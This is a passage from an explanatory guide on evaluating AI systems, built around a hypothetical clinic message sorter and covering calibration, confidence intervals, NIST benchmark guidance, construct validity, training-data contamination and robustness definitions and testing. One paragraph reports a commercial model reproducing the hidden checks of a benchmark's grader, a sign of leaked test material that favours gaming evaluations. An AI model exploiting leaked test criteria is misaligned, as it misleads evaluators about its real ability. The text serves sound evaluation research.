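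*Calibration* is the match between a model's scores and actual frequencies. In a calibrated model, 30% of the messages with a score of 0.3 turn out to be urgent, and in general P(urgent | score = *p*) = *p*. Assessors usually check this by grouping messages with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its share of urgent messages. A model can rank messages well and still be poorly calibrated. If the vendor halved every score, the AUC would stay the same but the probabilities would be wrong. If 2% of messages were urgent, a model that gave every message a score of 0.02 would be calibrated, but its scores could not distinguish urgent messages from the rest.

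With calibrated scores, the clinics can work out a cut-off from how harmful each kind of error is. Flagging a message is worthwhile when 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. The average message, at 2%, is above this cut-off, so it makes sense for nurses to read every message when they have no model.

Wrong answers in the test data can especially distort measurements of calibration. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a customer-service test in which some reference answers were wrong, so AI agents that were confident and correct looked overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's measured ability to predict its own failures improved. The clinics could ask a second clinician to review messages where a confident model disagrees with the label. They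 should also include a random sample of the other messages, because otherwise the corrections will all favour the model.

### Confidence intervals and subgroups

The sorter caught 180 of 200 urgent messages, but another day's 200 would have given a slightly different result. For a recall of *r* measured on *n* urgent messages, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

*r* ± 1.96 √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*) = 0.90 ± 1.96 √(0.90 × 0.10/200) = 0.90 ± 0.042.

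The true recall could plausibly be from about 86% to 94%. The test used 10,000 messages, but recall is calculated from only the 200 urgent ones. Specificity, which depends on the other 9,800, has an interval of less than half a point either way. To narrow the interval for recall to two points either way, the clinics would need about 860 urgent messages, and clinicians would have to label more than four days of traffic to find them.

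If the clinics require a recall of at least 90%, a measured recall of exactly 90% does not establish that the system meets that minimum. If the system had caught 188 of the 200, the interval would run from about 91% to 97%, and the evidence would be much stronger. The formula assumes that the messages are independent, but five messages from one patient about the same pain add less information than five from different patients. The formula also becomes unreliable near 0% or 100%, which is a problem when measuring rare failures.

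An overall figure can hide a group for whom the system works badly, as in the earlier example of the Spanish messages. But splitting the results by group leaves fewer cases in each. If 9 of this test's 20 misses are among 30 urgent messages in Spanish, recall is 70% in Spanish and 93.5% in English, and the interval for Spanish is 16 points either way. The clinics can be fairly sure there is a gap, but not how large it is. They would need about 500 urgent Spanish messages to measure that recall to within four points, so they should collect extra ones.

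If the clinics compare 20 groups, one may look bad by chance, so they should check that result on new messages before acting on it. Groups can also look equal on one metric and unequal on another. At 90% recall and 95% specificity in every group, precision would be 43% in a group where 4% of messages are urgent and 15% in a group where 1% are. Given how the clinics weigh the two kinds of error, comparing recall across groups is more important than comparing precision.

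### Separating the sources of uncertainty

Language models add another source of variation, because the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Evaluators usually test these models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026, report AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that a single benchmark score can stand for. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well the model does on the questions in the benchmark, while *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions.

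The average score is a reasonable estimate of both, but the uncertainty differs. Let *B* be the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others, and *W* the variance within questions, which arises because the model is inconsistent. If an evaluator runs each of *n* questions *k* times, then in the simplest case the squared standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: *W*/(*nk*)

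generalized accuracy: *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*).

Suppose the clinics instruct a general-purpose language model to sort messages, and it catches 90% of 200 urgent ones on average. If it catches the same 180 every time, *W* is zero. The clinics then know exactly how the model does on those 200 messages, but repeated runs leave the uncertainty about future ones at 4.2 points. If it instead catches half of the messages every time and each of the others 80% of the time, *B* is 0.01 and *W* is 0.08. Ten runs per message would then reduce the uncertainty about future messages from 4.2 points to 1.9, but getting below 1.4 would require more messages, regardless of the number of runs.

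Evaluators often estimate the standard error of a model's accuracy by dividing the standard deviation of its question scores by √*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. NIST found that this gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of questions, but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the choice of measure can change the conclusion.

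The next step in AI 800-3 is to replace the plain average with a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), a technique that is common in other fields and rare in AI evaluation. A basic version is

ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *a*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ, with *u*ᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly, *a*ⱼ is the model's ability and *u*ᵢ is how easy the question is. A model with an ability of 2.2 has a 90% chance of answering a typical question correctly. On a harder question with *u* = −2, the chance drops to 55%. The evaluator estimates the values of *a*ⱼ and *u*ᵢ together, then averages each model's chance of answering correctly over the distribution of *u*ᵢ to estimate its generalized accuracy.

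NIST tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the GLMM gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to the plain average, with narrower intervals. The gain in precision can be considerable. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used a model of the same form. For one comparison between a human reviewer and GPT-5.2, the *p*-value fell from a borderline 0.046 under a simpler method to below 0.001. But the added precision comes partly from extra assumptions, such as that difficulties are normally distributed. NIST acknowledges this and notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions.

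The method also showed that the difficulty labels assigned by GPQA-Diamond's question writers were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. In another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. A developer would therefore want to work on the particular table questions that models get wrong and to make answers to the logic questions more consistent.

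Repeated runs cost money, so researchers are looking for ways to use fewer. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a related statistical model using five trials per task closely matched results from 80. But none of these methods can correct a badly chosen benchmark. For example, a narrow interval for generalized accuracy on exam questions gives almost no information about how well a system handles patients' messages.

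### NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks

NIST covers the wider process in a companion document, AI 800-2, which sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March, and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It still appears to be a draft, and the international network's July 2026 guidance linked to that first version.

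NIST's draft divides evaluation into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should first document what they want to measure, whether each benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy, and how they will use the result. The test procedure should allow fair comparison between models, resemble real use and keep costs under control. NIST treats the choice of whether to allow internet access as particularly important, because a model that can search the web may find the answers. Reports should include confidence intervals or standard errors, and claims should not go beyond what the benchmark covers. NIST considers automated benchmarks best for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and weaker where people work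 alongside the system. The clinics' nurses work alongside the system, so a benchmark could be only one part of the assessment.

The public comments point to two gaps. The Princeton researchers want reliability over repeated runs to become a standard objective alongside accuracy. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations, asks for results in high-stakes uses to be broken down by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. After testing whether language models steer homebuyers by race when recommending houses, the alliance concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure, and that a well-run test can still miss discrimination if detecting it was not an objective. This seems right, and it also applies to the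 clinics' Spanish messages.

NIST has since moved on to uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. This is closer to what the clinics need to know. In November, NIST opened comments on a new draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### Whether a test measures what it names

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. A high score on a test called "medical reasoning" might reflect reasoning, a good memory for textbooks or skill at multiple-choice questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

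*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) provides the best evidence on how common this problem is. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks, drawn from the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% took at least some questions from whatever data was easily available.

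That last figure is also a problem for generalized accuracy, which assumes that the questions are a fair sample of some larger set. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would be a poor guide to its performance with larger numbers.

When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately, and the review's sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the overall pattern is hard to dismiss.

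Bean and colleagues recommend defining the concept precisely, testing its parts separately and checking for unrelated skills that affect the score. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a special format, so a model could know the answer and still fail on formatting. They also recommend studying the errors. If most of the messages the sorter misses contain spelling mistakes, the test is partly measuring spelling. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, and advises checking automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample.

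### Test questions in the training data

A model can score well because it has seen the questions before, a problem known as *contamination*. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes: developers collect the benchmark's files from the web, collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, use benchmark-like questions in later training, or deliberately include the test to raise the score. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies is not enough, because paraphrases and fragments of solutions can still lead a model to the answer.

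*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually direct evidence of leaked test questions. The researchers gave four publicly available base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, and let each model continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. One reproduced problem included the original's misspelling "examble". For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and zero.

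They then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, taking it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 77.95 to 76.48. The adjusted score is better read as a cautious lower limit than as an estimate of ability, because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway. For example, ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.66, but only about 3.7% of the problems had not leaked, and ERNIE solved practically all of those. This does not prove that ERNIE is good at programming either, since it may have seen the remaining problems in a form the method could not detect.

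The same study found signs of leakage in a finished product. One task asked AI agents to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach but did not mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden grading test checked. An automatic judge found hidden rules of this kind in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3.

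Detection of contamination is still unreliable in general. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method works consistently across types of contamination and stages of training. Prevention is therefore more promising. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some questions and generating new ones by computer. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation keeps its data in a closed environment to prevent contamination, and its first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. However, outsiders cannot inspect secret questions for errors or poor construct validity. Qin and colleagues propose that developers publish adjusted scores and reports on how they removed test data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) presents a method intended to suppress the effect of contamination while the model is answering.

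The clinics have an easier solution than most, because their patients' messages have never been on the public web. They can test on recent messages that the vendor has not seen, after checking that none of last year's messages went into the vendor's training data. If the test runs on the vendor's servers, the contract should forbid the vendor from training on the messages. Otherwise, the clinics will need a new test set for the next version.

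## How robustness is defined

The sorter's recall of 90% was measured on one day's messages. On other days, patients may dictate messages to their phones, a flu wave may change the usual complaints, or a new clinic may join the portal. Robustness is how well the sorter maintains that recall under such changes. The official definitions share this idea but differ on which changes count.

### The official definitions

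The International Organization for Standardization's trustworthiness vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723 (ISO, 2022), defines robustness as a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". ISO took this wording from another vocabulary and replaced "any" with "a variety of". The change was sensible because no system maintains its performance under all circumstances, but the new wording doesn't specify which circumstances count, or how many.

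ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems, keeps the phrase "any circumstances". It requires functional correctness to hold up against unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid inputs, external interference and environmental conditions (ISO, 2023). The model lists reliability among the environmental conditions but also classes robustness as part of reliability, so each concept contains the other. ISO will replace this edition with a second one. The draft from the European standards committee, *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (CEN, 2025), keeps a clause on robustness, and its list of main changes does not include robustness.

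A draft of the third part of ISO/IEC 24029, a series on neural networks, also starts from "any circumstances" but then narrows the phrase (ISO, 2025). An assessor has to state the system's intended domain, the range of inputs it should handle, and say whether a test concerns conditions inside or outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, background noise and borrowed English terms are inside the domain, and Austrian German is outside.

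NIST adopts the TS 5723 wording and adds that robustness covers uses "not initially anticipated" and that a system in an unexpected setting should minimise potential harm to people.

The EU AI Act requires robustness without defining it. AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, reproduces Article 15. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Under paragraph 4, they must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. If a system continues to learn in use, providers must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs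 influence later inputs. Recital 75, in the Act's preamble, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when anomalies occur or the system leaves set boundaries.

Article 15 contains no metric or threshold. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage work on measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare levels of accuracy, but not of robustness, in the instructions for use.

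| Definition | What must hold | Against which changes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, TS 5723 | Level of performance | "A variety of circumstances" | Which circumstances; how much loss is acceptable |
| ISO, 25059 | Functional correctness | "Any circumstances", with examples | Any limit on the circumstances; acceptable loss |
| ISO, draft 24029-3 | Performance, or a stated response to a change | Stated conditions inside or outside the intended domain | Values for the thresholds, which the assessor sets; systems without neural networks |
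| NIST | Performance; limited harm in unexpected settings | A variety of circumstances, including unanticipated uses | How to identify such uses; acceptable loss |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 and recital 75 | Consistent performance; resilience; safe interruption | Errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations | A definition, metrics and thresholds |

### Robustness of what, and to what

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that a general definition cannot guide a test until the assessor has settled which aspect of performance has to stay stable (*robustness of what*) and which changes the system has to withstand (*robustness to what*). For example, a filter that selects harmless videos for children needs stable precision, while the clinics mainly need stable recall.

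The changes relevant to robustness depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of image-recognition networks in medicine. One network looked for kidney cancer in tissue images, and the researchers attacked it with six methods of altering an image to mislead a model, each at three strengths. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and the researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and also tested it on American images. Both teams compared the AUC before and after the change, but a good result against attacks is no reason to expect a good result on patients from another country. The comparison shows that the two teams understood robustness differently, but it doesn't establish that either chose the right changes to test, since someone could tamper with X-rays too.

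### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) break robustness into four parts. The *target* is what should stay stable, and the *modifier* is what changes. The *domain* is the set of changes under consideration, which may extend beyond the system's intended domain in ISO's sense. The *tolerance* is the largest acceptable effect on the target. Their account is causal, so robustness depends on whether the target would stay stable if someone changed the modifier, even if nobody ever does. For example, a sorter that has never received a dictated message may still lack robustness to dictation.

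With performance as the target, the definition becomes

*P*(*m*₀) − *P*(*m*) ≤ *τ* for every *m* in *D*,

where *P*(*m*) is performance under condition *m*, *m*₀ is the baseline condition, *D* is the domain and *τ* is the tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote's own formula uses a distance, so a large improvement would also count as instability. The one-sided version suits performance better, because the clinics would not mind if recall went up.

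Suppose the clinics set a tolerance of three points and get these results:

| Way of writing | Share of urgent messages | Recall | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly typed (baseline) | 60% | 90% | – |
| Many typing errors | 20% | 89% | 1 point |
| Dictated to a phone | 15% | 88% | 2 points |
| Heavy abbreviations | 5% | 82% | 8 points |

The sorter is not robust, because one drop exceeds three points. If the vendor removes abbreviations from the domain, the same software passes. The choice of domain therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the results. ISO's draft on neural networks requires assessors to document the intended domain and to set the threshold before the assessment.

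Including every possible condition would not solve this. Freiesleben and Grote point to the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning, which imply that every model does worse on some data. The acceptable loss in performance also has to depend on the use. They would allow less for a clinical system than for a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

The formula compares a system only with itself, so a system can be stable and still perform badly. A sorter that never flags anything has a recall of zero under all four conditions, so its recall never drops and it passes. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat good performance under ordinary conditions as a precondition for a meaningful analysis. The tolerance can also mislead a buyer in less extreme cases. If one product's recall falls from 95% to 89% and another's stays at 80%, only the second meets the three-point tolerance,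 although the first has higher recall throughout. The clinics should add a minimum, such as *P*(*m*) ≥ 87% for every *m* in *D*, and give it priority over the tolerance.

Stability can even be a bad sign. Freiesleben and Grote mention saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's decision. Researchers found that some of these maps were insensitive to the specifics of the model, which makes them doubtful explanations of it.

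### Worst case and average case

The formula above is a worst-case standard, because a single bad condition is enough to fail it. An average-case standard weights each drop by how common the condition is:

∑ *w*(*m*) [*P*(*m*₀) − *P*(*m*)] ≤ *τ*, where the weights *w* add up to 1.

The average drop in the example is 0.9 points, so the sorter now passes. This figure is useful for planning because it amounts to about two extra misses a day among 200 urgent messages. But it does not show that the sorter would miss nearly one in five urgent messages from patients who use heavy abbreviations.

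Freiesleben and Grote use "robustness" only for worst-case analysis and call weighted analysis "uncertainty quantification". They warn that weighted analysis can produce optimistic estimates when a devastating condition is unlikely, and that there is often no sound basis for the weights. The weights are particularly doubtful if someone is trying to defeat the system, because an attacker can choose the worst condition every time. For the clinics, whether the sorter passes should depend on the worst-case standard, and the average can help with staffing.

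The worst-case figure, 88% for dictated messages, is itself an average over many messages. ISO's draft describes three measures that an assessor can compare with a threshold: the drop in performance, the share of test cases that fail, and the estimated probability that the system violates a required property. All three rely on samples. ISO (2023) notes in ISO/IEC 24029-2, the second part of the series, that statistical analysis can demonstrate stable performance but that proving it takes some form of formal analysis. The clinics can test four ways of writing but not every possible misspelling.

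### Local and global robustness

A *local* property concerns inputs close to one particular input. In AESIA's example, an image classifier that recognises a car must still recognise it in the same picture rotated by five degrees. The result holds only for that picture. A *global* property holds for every input in a defined range. AESIA advises providers of high-risk systems to verify both kinds.

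Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, shows that the most obvious global property asks too much. A model *f* is locally robust at an input *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ whose distance from *x* is less than *ε*.

The obvious global version requires local robustness at every realistic input, with the same *ε*. Suppose that a chain of realistic messages, each less than *ε* from the last, leads from "crushing chest pain" to "please renew my prescription". If a globally robust sorter flags the first message, it must also flag the second, then the third, and so on to the prescription request. If such chains connect all messages, a globally robust sorter must flag either all of them or none.

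Hornischer thinks that letting *ε* vary between inputs avoids the problem but is too weak, and that a probabilistic version is a promising start. For practical testing, it also helps to include only changes that leave the right answer the same, such as misspelling "chest". Adding "no" before "chest pain" would be excluded because it changes the right answer. But if a series of harmless changes can turn any urgent message into any other, a perfectly robust system would still have to flag all of them or none. Assessors therefore have to accept some rate of failure.

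The argument does not rule out other kinds of global guarantees. For example, the clinics could require the software to send every message with a photograph to a nurse, and check its routing rule to confirm that it does.

### AESIA's four properties

AESIA describes robustness through several properties, four of which concern how a system's behaviour depends on its inputs or surroundings.

*Stability* is the degree to which the output may change, in a controlled way, when inputs vary within a specific domain. *Sensitivity* is the degree to which the output may vary when inputs change, usually with a numerical limit. These definitions are nearly the same. ISO's draft separates them more clearly, because stability there means that the output does not change at all, and sensitivity means that it stays within a certain range. For stability, a misspelling should leave the sorter's flag unchanged.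 For sensitivity, the clinics might also require that the misspelling move the underlying score by no more than 0.05. AESIA's example of sensitivity is an insulin pump that has to keep doses within the manufacturer's limits.

*Relevance* is the size of each input's effect on the output. Checking it helps confirm that a system is accurate for the right reasons, for example because it relies on the symptoms in a message and not the signature. ISO cautions that people's biases can affect how they interpret these results, and that an explanation of one output may not apply to another.

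*Reachability* applies to AI agents, which act repeatedly and respond to the results. It is whether an agent can reach a defined set of states, either goals or failures to avoid. It matters little for a sorter that only flags messages. If the clinics let an agent reply to patients and close messages, they would want to know whether any sequence of actions could end with the agent closing an urgent message that no nurse had read. ISO warns that sampling can miss such sequences.

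### Reliability, resilience and security

Reliability is one of three terms that overlap with robustness. In the TS 5723 vocabulary, *reliability* means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, whereas robustness is about conditions that change. A sorter could run for a year without a fault on typed messages and still do badly on dictated ones. AESIA instead uses "reliability" to mean consistency between earlier and later estimates.

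*Resilience* is the ability to maintain functions through internal or external change and to "degrade gracefully" when necessary. If the model crashes and the portal puts all messages back in order of arrival for nurses to read, the clinics' system is resilient, even though the model's recall has dropped to zero.

*Security* is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts that aim to cause harm or damage. Inputs designed to fool a model belong to both security and robustness. ISO's draft classes them under robustness, while the AI Act covers them under cybersecurity, in Article 15(5). An assessor who works from only one of these documents should check that colleagues are not each leaving these attacks to someone else.

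The Act also describes robustness as resilience, which affects what counts as a pass. Under the formula, a model that stops working has failed, whereas recital 75 says a safe interruption can be part of a robust design. ISO's draft similarly allows organisational measures, such as detecting a problem and handing control to a person. These views are compatible if the clinics measure the whole system. For example, if the software detects a garbled message and sends it to a nurse, the patient still gets a call even though the model could not process the message.

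### Scale and use as the things that vary

The "circumstances" in the general definition can include more than spelling or noise. Freiesleben and Grote allow almost any part of a system's development and deployment to be the modifier, as long as it comes before the target. Stability across scales and varied uses is therefore one reading of robustness under the same definition. The modifier is the number of messages, users or steps for scale, and the setting, population or purpose for varied uses.

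The target may need to change, however. If the clinics grow from 10,000 messages a day to 100,000, the model's recall of urgent messages may stay at 90%, but it will raise 6,700 flags a day instead of 670, and patients will wait longer. A better target for scale is the share of urgent patients who get a call within the hour.

A new setting can lower overall performance even if the model performs as well as before on each kind of message. In the earlier test, recall was 70% for Spanish messages and 93.5% for English ones, and 15% of the urgent messages were in Spanish. At a clinic where half of the urgent messages are in Spanish, overall recall would be about 82% instead of 90%. ISO's draft has a similar example, in which a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women is used by a group that is 80% male.

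### Failures in uses the maker never intended

The definitions conflict most over unintended uses. Suppose a cancer hospital buys the sorter. The vendor built it for general clinics, where a mild fever can usually wait, but for patients having chemotherapy even a mild fever can be an emergency. Its recall at the hospital is 60%.

The vendor could argue that robustness only makes sense relative to a stated domain, and that it met its tolerance on the messages it had promised to handle. AESIA's guide partly supports this because it treats robustness as inseparable from the field of application and the intended purpose. The hospital could cite NIST's wording, which covers uses that the maker did not anticipate. AESIA also advises providers to include reasonably foreseeable misuse in their analysis, and the vendor could easily have foreseen that a hospital would buy a medical message sorter.

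Part of this disagreement comes from treating a measurement as a judgement about who is at fault. The drop to 60% is a fact about the sorter, whoever is responsible for it. ISO's draft takes this view of the German speech recogniser: testing it on Austrian German does not imply that anyone designed it for Austrians, but users can learn from the result what to expect. Blame depends on other facts, such as whether the vendor could have foreseen the use and whether it gave a clear warning. A vendor that marketed the sorter to hospitals without mentioning chemotherapy would deserve much of the blame, but if the hospital had ignored an explicit exclusion, most of the blame would be the hospital's.

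NIST seems to expect a system to perform as well in unanticipated uses as in expected ones, and to limit harm there. No maker can show the first for uses that nobody has thought of. The second is more reasonable, because a system can limit harm without doing the task well, for example by passing unfamiliar messages to a nurse. AESIA similarly expects high-risk systems to detect when they are operating outside their intended domain. But such a detector can also fail, and nobody can test it on unimagined uses. NIST's extension is therefore a good aim for designers, but an assessor can only pass or fail a system on uses that someone has specified.

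## Testing robustness to changed inputs

To find out whether the sorter is robust, the clinics have to test it on changed messages. A *perturbation* is a specified change to a system's input or surroundings. The tester runs the system on ordinary inputs, applies the perturbation, runs it again and measures how much performance drops.

### The procedure

The tester starts with a baseline. Tamponi and colleagues assume a finished system whose performance under normal conditions is already known. For the sorter, the baseline is a recall of 90% on 200 urgent messages. The tester has to keep the model version, the cut-off and any instructions to the model the same in both runs to know what caused a difference.

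The choice of perturbations depends on the use case, the data and the model. Patients are often worried and typing on a phone, so hurried writing matters more than, say, unusual fonts. The data are text, so testers can change characters, words or sentences. Different types of model also have different weaknesses. A plain search for alarming phrases will miss any phrase that a patient misspells, while a language model may process the misspelling correctly but produce a different output when its instructions change.

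ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft third part of the 24029 series, describes two ways to find perturbations. Working top-down, the tester breaks the intended domain into conditions, such as weather and lighting for a self-driving car. Working bottom-up, the tester collects failures from real data and groups them. The clinics can do both by listing the ways people write and reading last year's messages that nurses misunderstood.

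Next, the draft requires the team to set the tolerance before anyone has seen a result, and to justify it in writing. A team that already knew its system had lost nine points would be tempted to set the tolerance at ten.

The tester then runs each perturbation separately where possible, followed by realistic combinations, since a patient who dictates a message may also use abbreviations. For each perturbation, the report should give the baseline, the result, the drop in performance and its uncertainty, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

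In AESIA's version of the procedure, a provider whose system is not robust enough changes the requirements, experiments or data and repeats the cycle until the system passes. This is reasonable during development, but the final run should use messages the team has not seen, as with the choice of a cut-off.

### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

The ISO/IEC 24029 series divides the methods for assessing neural networks into three families, which offer different kinds of guarantee.

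*Statistical methods* estimate a loss or failure rate from a sample. If the sorter handles 600 randomly misspelt messages without failure, the true failure rate for misspellings of that kind is probably below 0.5% (as a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is 3/*n* for *n* messages). The estimate does not cover other kinds of misspelling, and failures are still possible even when the rate is very low. According to ISO/IEC, these methods can explore the whole input space and produce counterexamples, but cannot prove that none exist.

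Some statistical tests don't need labelled data. A tester can swap neighbouring letters in a message and check whether the urgency flag changes, without knowing whether the message was urgent. This makes it easy to test thousands of messages, but the test only measures consistency.

*Formal methods* prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range. One technique, abstract interpretation, replaces exact input values with ranges and calculates the range of possible outputs. Suppose a simple model calculates urgency as 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*, where *a* can be anything from 0.7 to 0.9 and *b* anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The score must then be between 0.55 and 0.75. If the cut-off is 0.5, the model will flag every combination of *a* and *b* in these ranges, so there is no need to test each one.

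In a large network, the ranges pass through many layers and tend to become wider than the range of outputs the network can produce. The method may then fail to prove a property that is true. AESIA notes that simple ranges scale to very large networks but are imprecise, while tighter approximations do not scale as well. Many formal methods also need access to the model's internal parameters, which a vendor may not give the clinics. A proof covers only the range of inputs that someone has specified, and it is much harder to specify every way a frightened parent might describe a fever than to specify a 1% change to every pixel.

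*Empirical methods* rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. A nurse who tries to confuse the sorter may find a weakness that nobody had listed. Her findings apply only to the situations she tried, and they don't provide a failure rate because she didn't choose her messages at random. In AESIA's example of an employee promotion system, the provider finds no suitable formal method, so it combines the other two kinds of method. The clinics will probably have to do the same.

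### AESIA's test on false police reports

AESIA's other example is a system that helps the police identify false reports of crimes. The provider concludes from its risk analysis that small variations in wording should not change the result, which might otherwise depend on a few keywords. The worst error is to classify a true report as false, because the police would then not deal with it properly.

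The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports and a broad set of general Spanish words. It makes new versions of each report by changing 5% of the words at random, then compares the system's responses to the new versions and the originals.

AESIA sets no tolerance and gives no results for this test, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that the provider tests 200 true and 200 false reports and allows at most 2% of the true ones to switch to "false". After the changes, 9 true reports (4.5%) switch to "false" and 5 false reports (2.5%) switch to "true". The system fails because 4.5% is over the 2% limit. The provider should report the two directions separately, because the overall rate of 3.5% doesn't show that the more serious error is also more common.

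The design has two weaknesses. First, random changes mostly replace unimportant words. If the system's decision depends on four of the 200 words, changing 10 at random leaves all four untouched about 81% of the time. Second, a random change may replace "not" or the name of a weapon and give the report a different meaning, in which case a changed output would not be evidence of a fault. The provider could address both problems by replacing influential words with synonyms and having a person check that the meaning is the same.

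AESIA adds a second check, in which the provider builds a simple function from word frequencies and compares its answers with the system's. AESIA classes this as an incomplete formal method, but that label seems too strong. The two could agree and both be wrong, and a good system should disagree with the simple function fairly often.

### Rewording the clinics' messages

The clinics can improve on random changes by asking nurses to rewrite each of the 200 urgent messages in different words while keeping every symptom, time and drug name. A clinician who has not seen the original then confirms that the new version is still urgent. The clinics set a tolerance of five points, rather than the three they allowed for typing style, because a rewrite changes more of the message.

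| | Flagged after rewording | Missed after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged originally | 156 | 24 | 180 |
| Missed originally | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

Recall falls nine points, from 90% to 81%, so the sorter fails the test. If every patient wrote like this, it would miss 18 more emergencies a day.

How sure can the clinics be? Because each message appears in both versions, the uncertainty depends on the messages whose result changed. If *b* messages went from flagged to missed and *c* went the other way, the approximate 95% interval for the loss is

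(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = 0.09 ± 0.052.

The true loss is plausibly between about 4 and 14 points. The clinics can be confident that rewording makes the sorter perform worse, but the loss could still be within the five-point tolerance. The sorter still fails because the vendor has to show that the loss is within that tolerance, and this test does not show it. With 800 messages and the same proportions, the interval would be about 6 to 12 points, entirely above the tolerance.

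The 24 lost messages are worth reading. If many of them use a phrase like "a tight band round my ribs" instead of "chest pain", the sorter probably relies on stock phrases, and the vendor may be able to fix that with more varied training data. The clinics should also reword ordinary messages, because a sorter that flags anything unfamiliar could keep its recall but raise more false alarms.

### Noise, new equipment and drift

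Tamponi and colleagues separate *natural robustness*, which concerns changes not intended to mislead the system, from *adversarial robustness*, which concerns deliberate manipulation. Natural changes include typing errors, background noise in a recording and sensor wear. A tester can imitate many of them, for example by adding increasingly strong electrical noise to a heart trace until the system fails.

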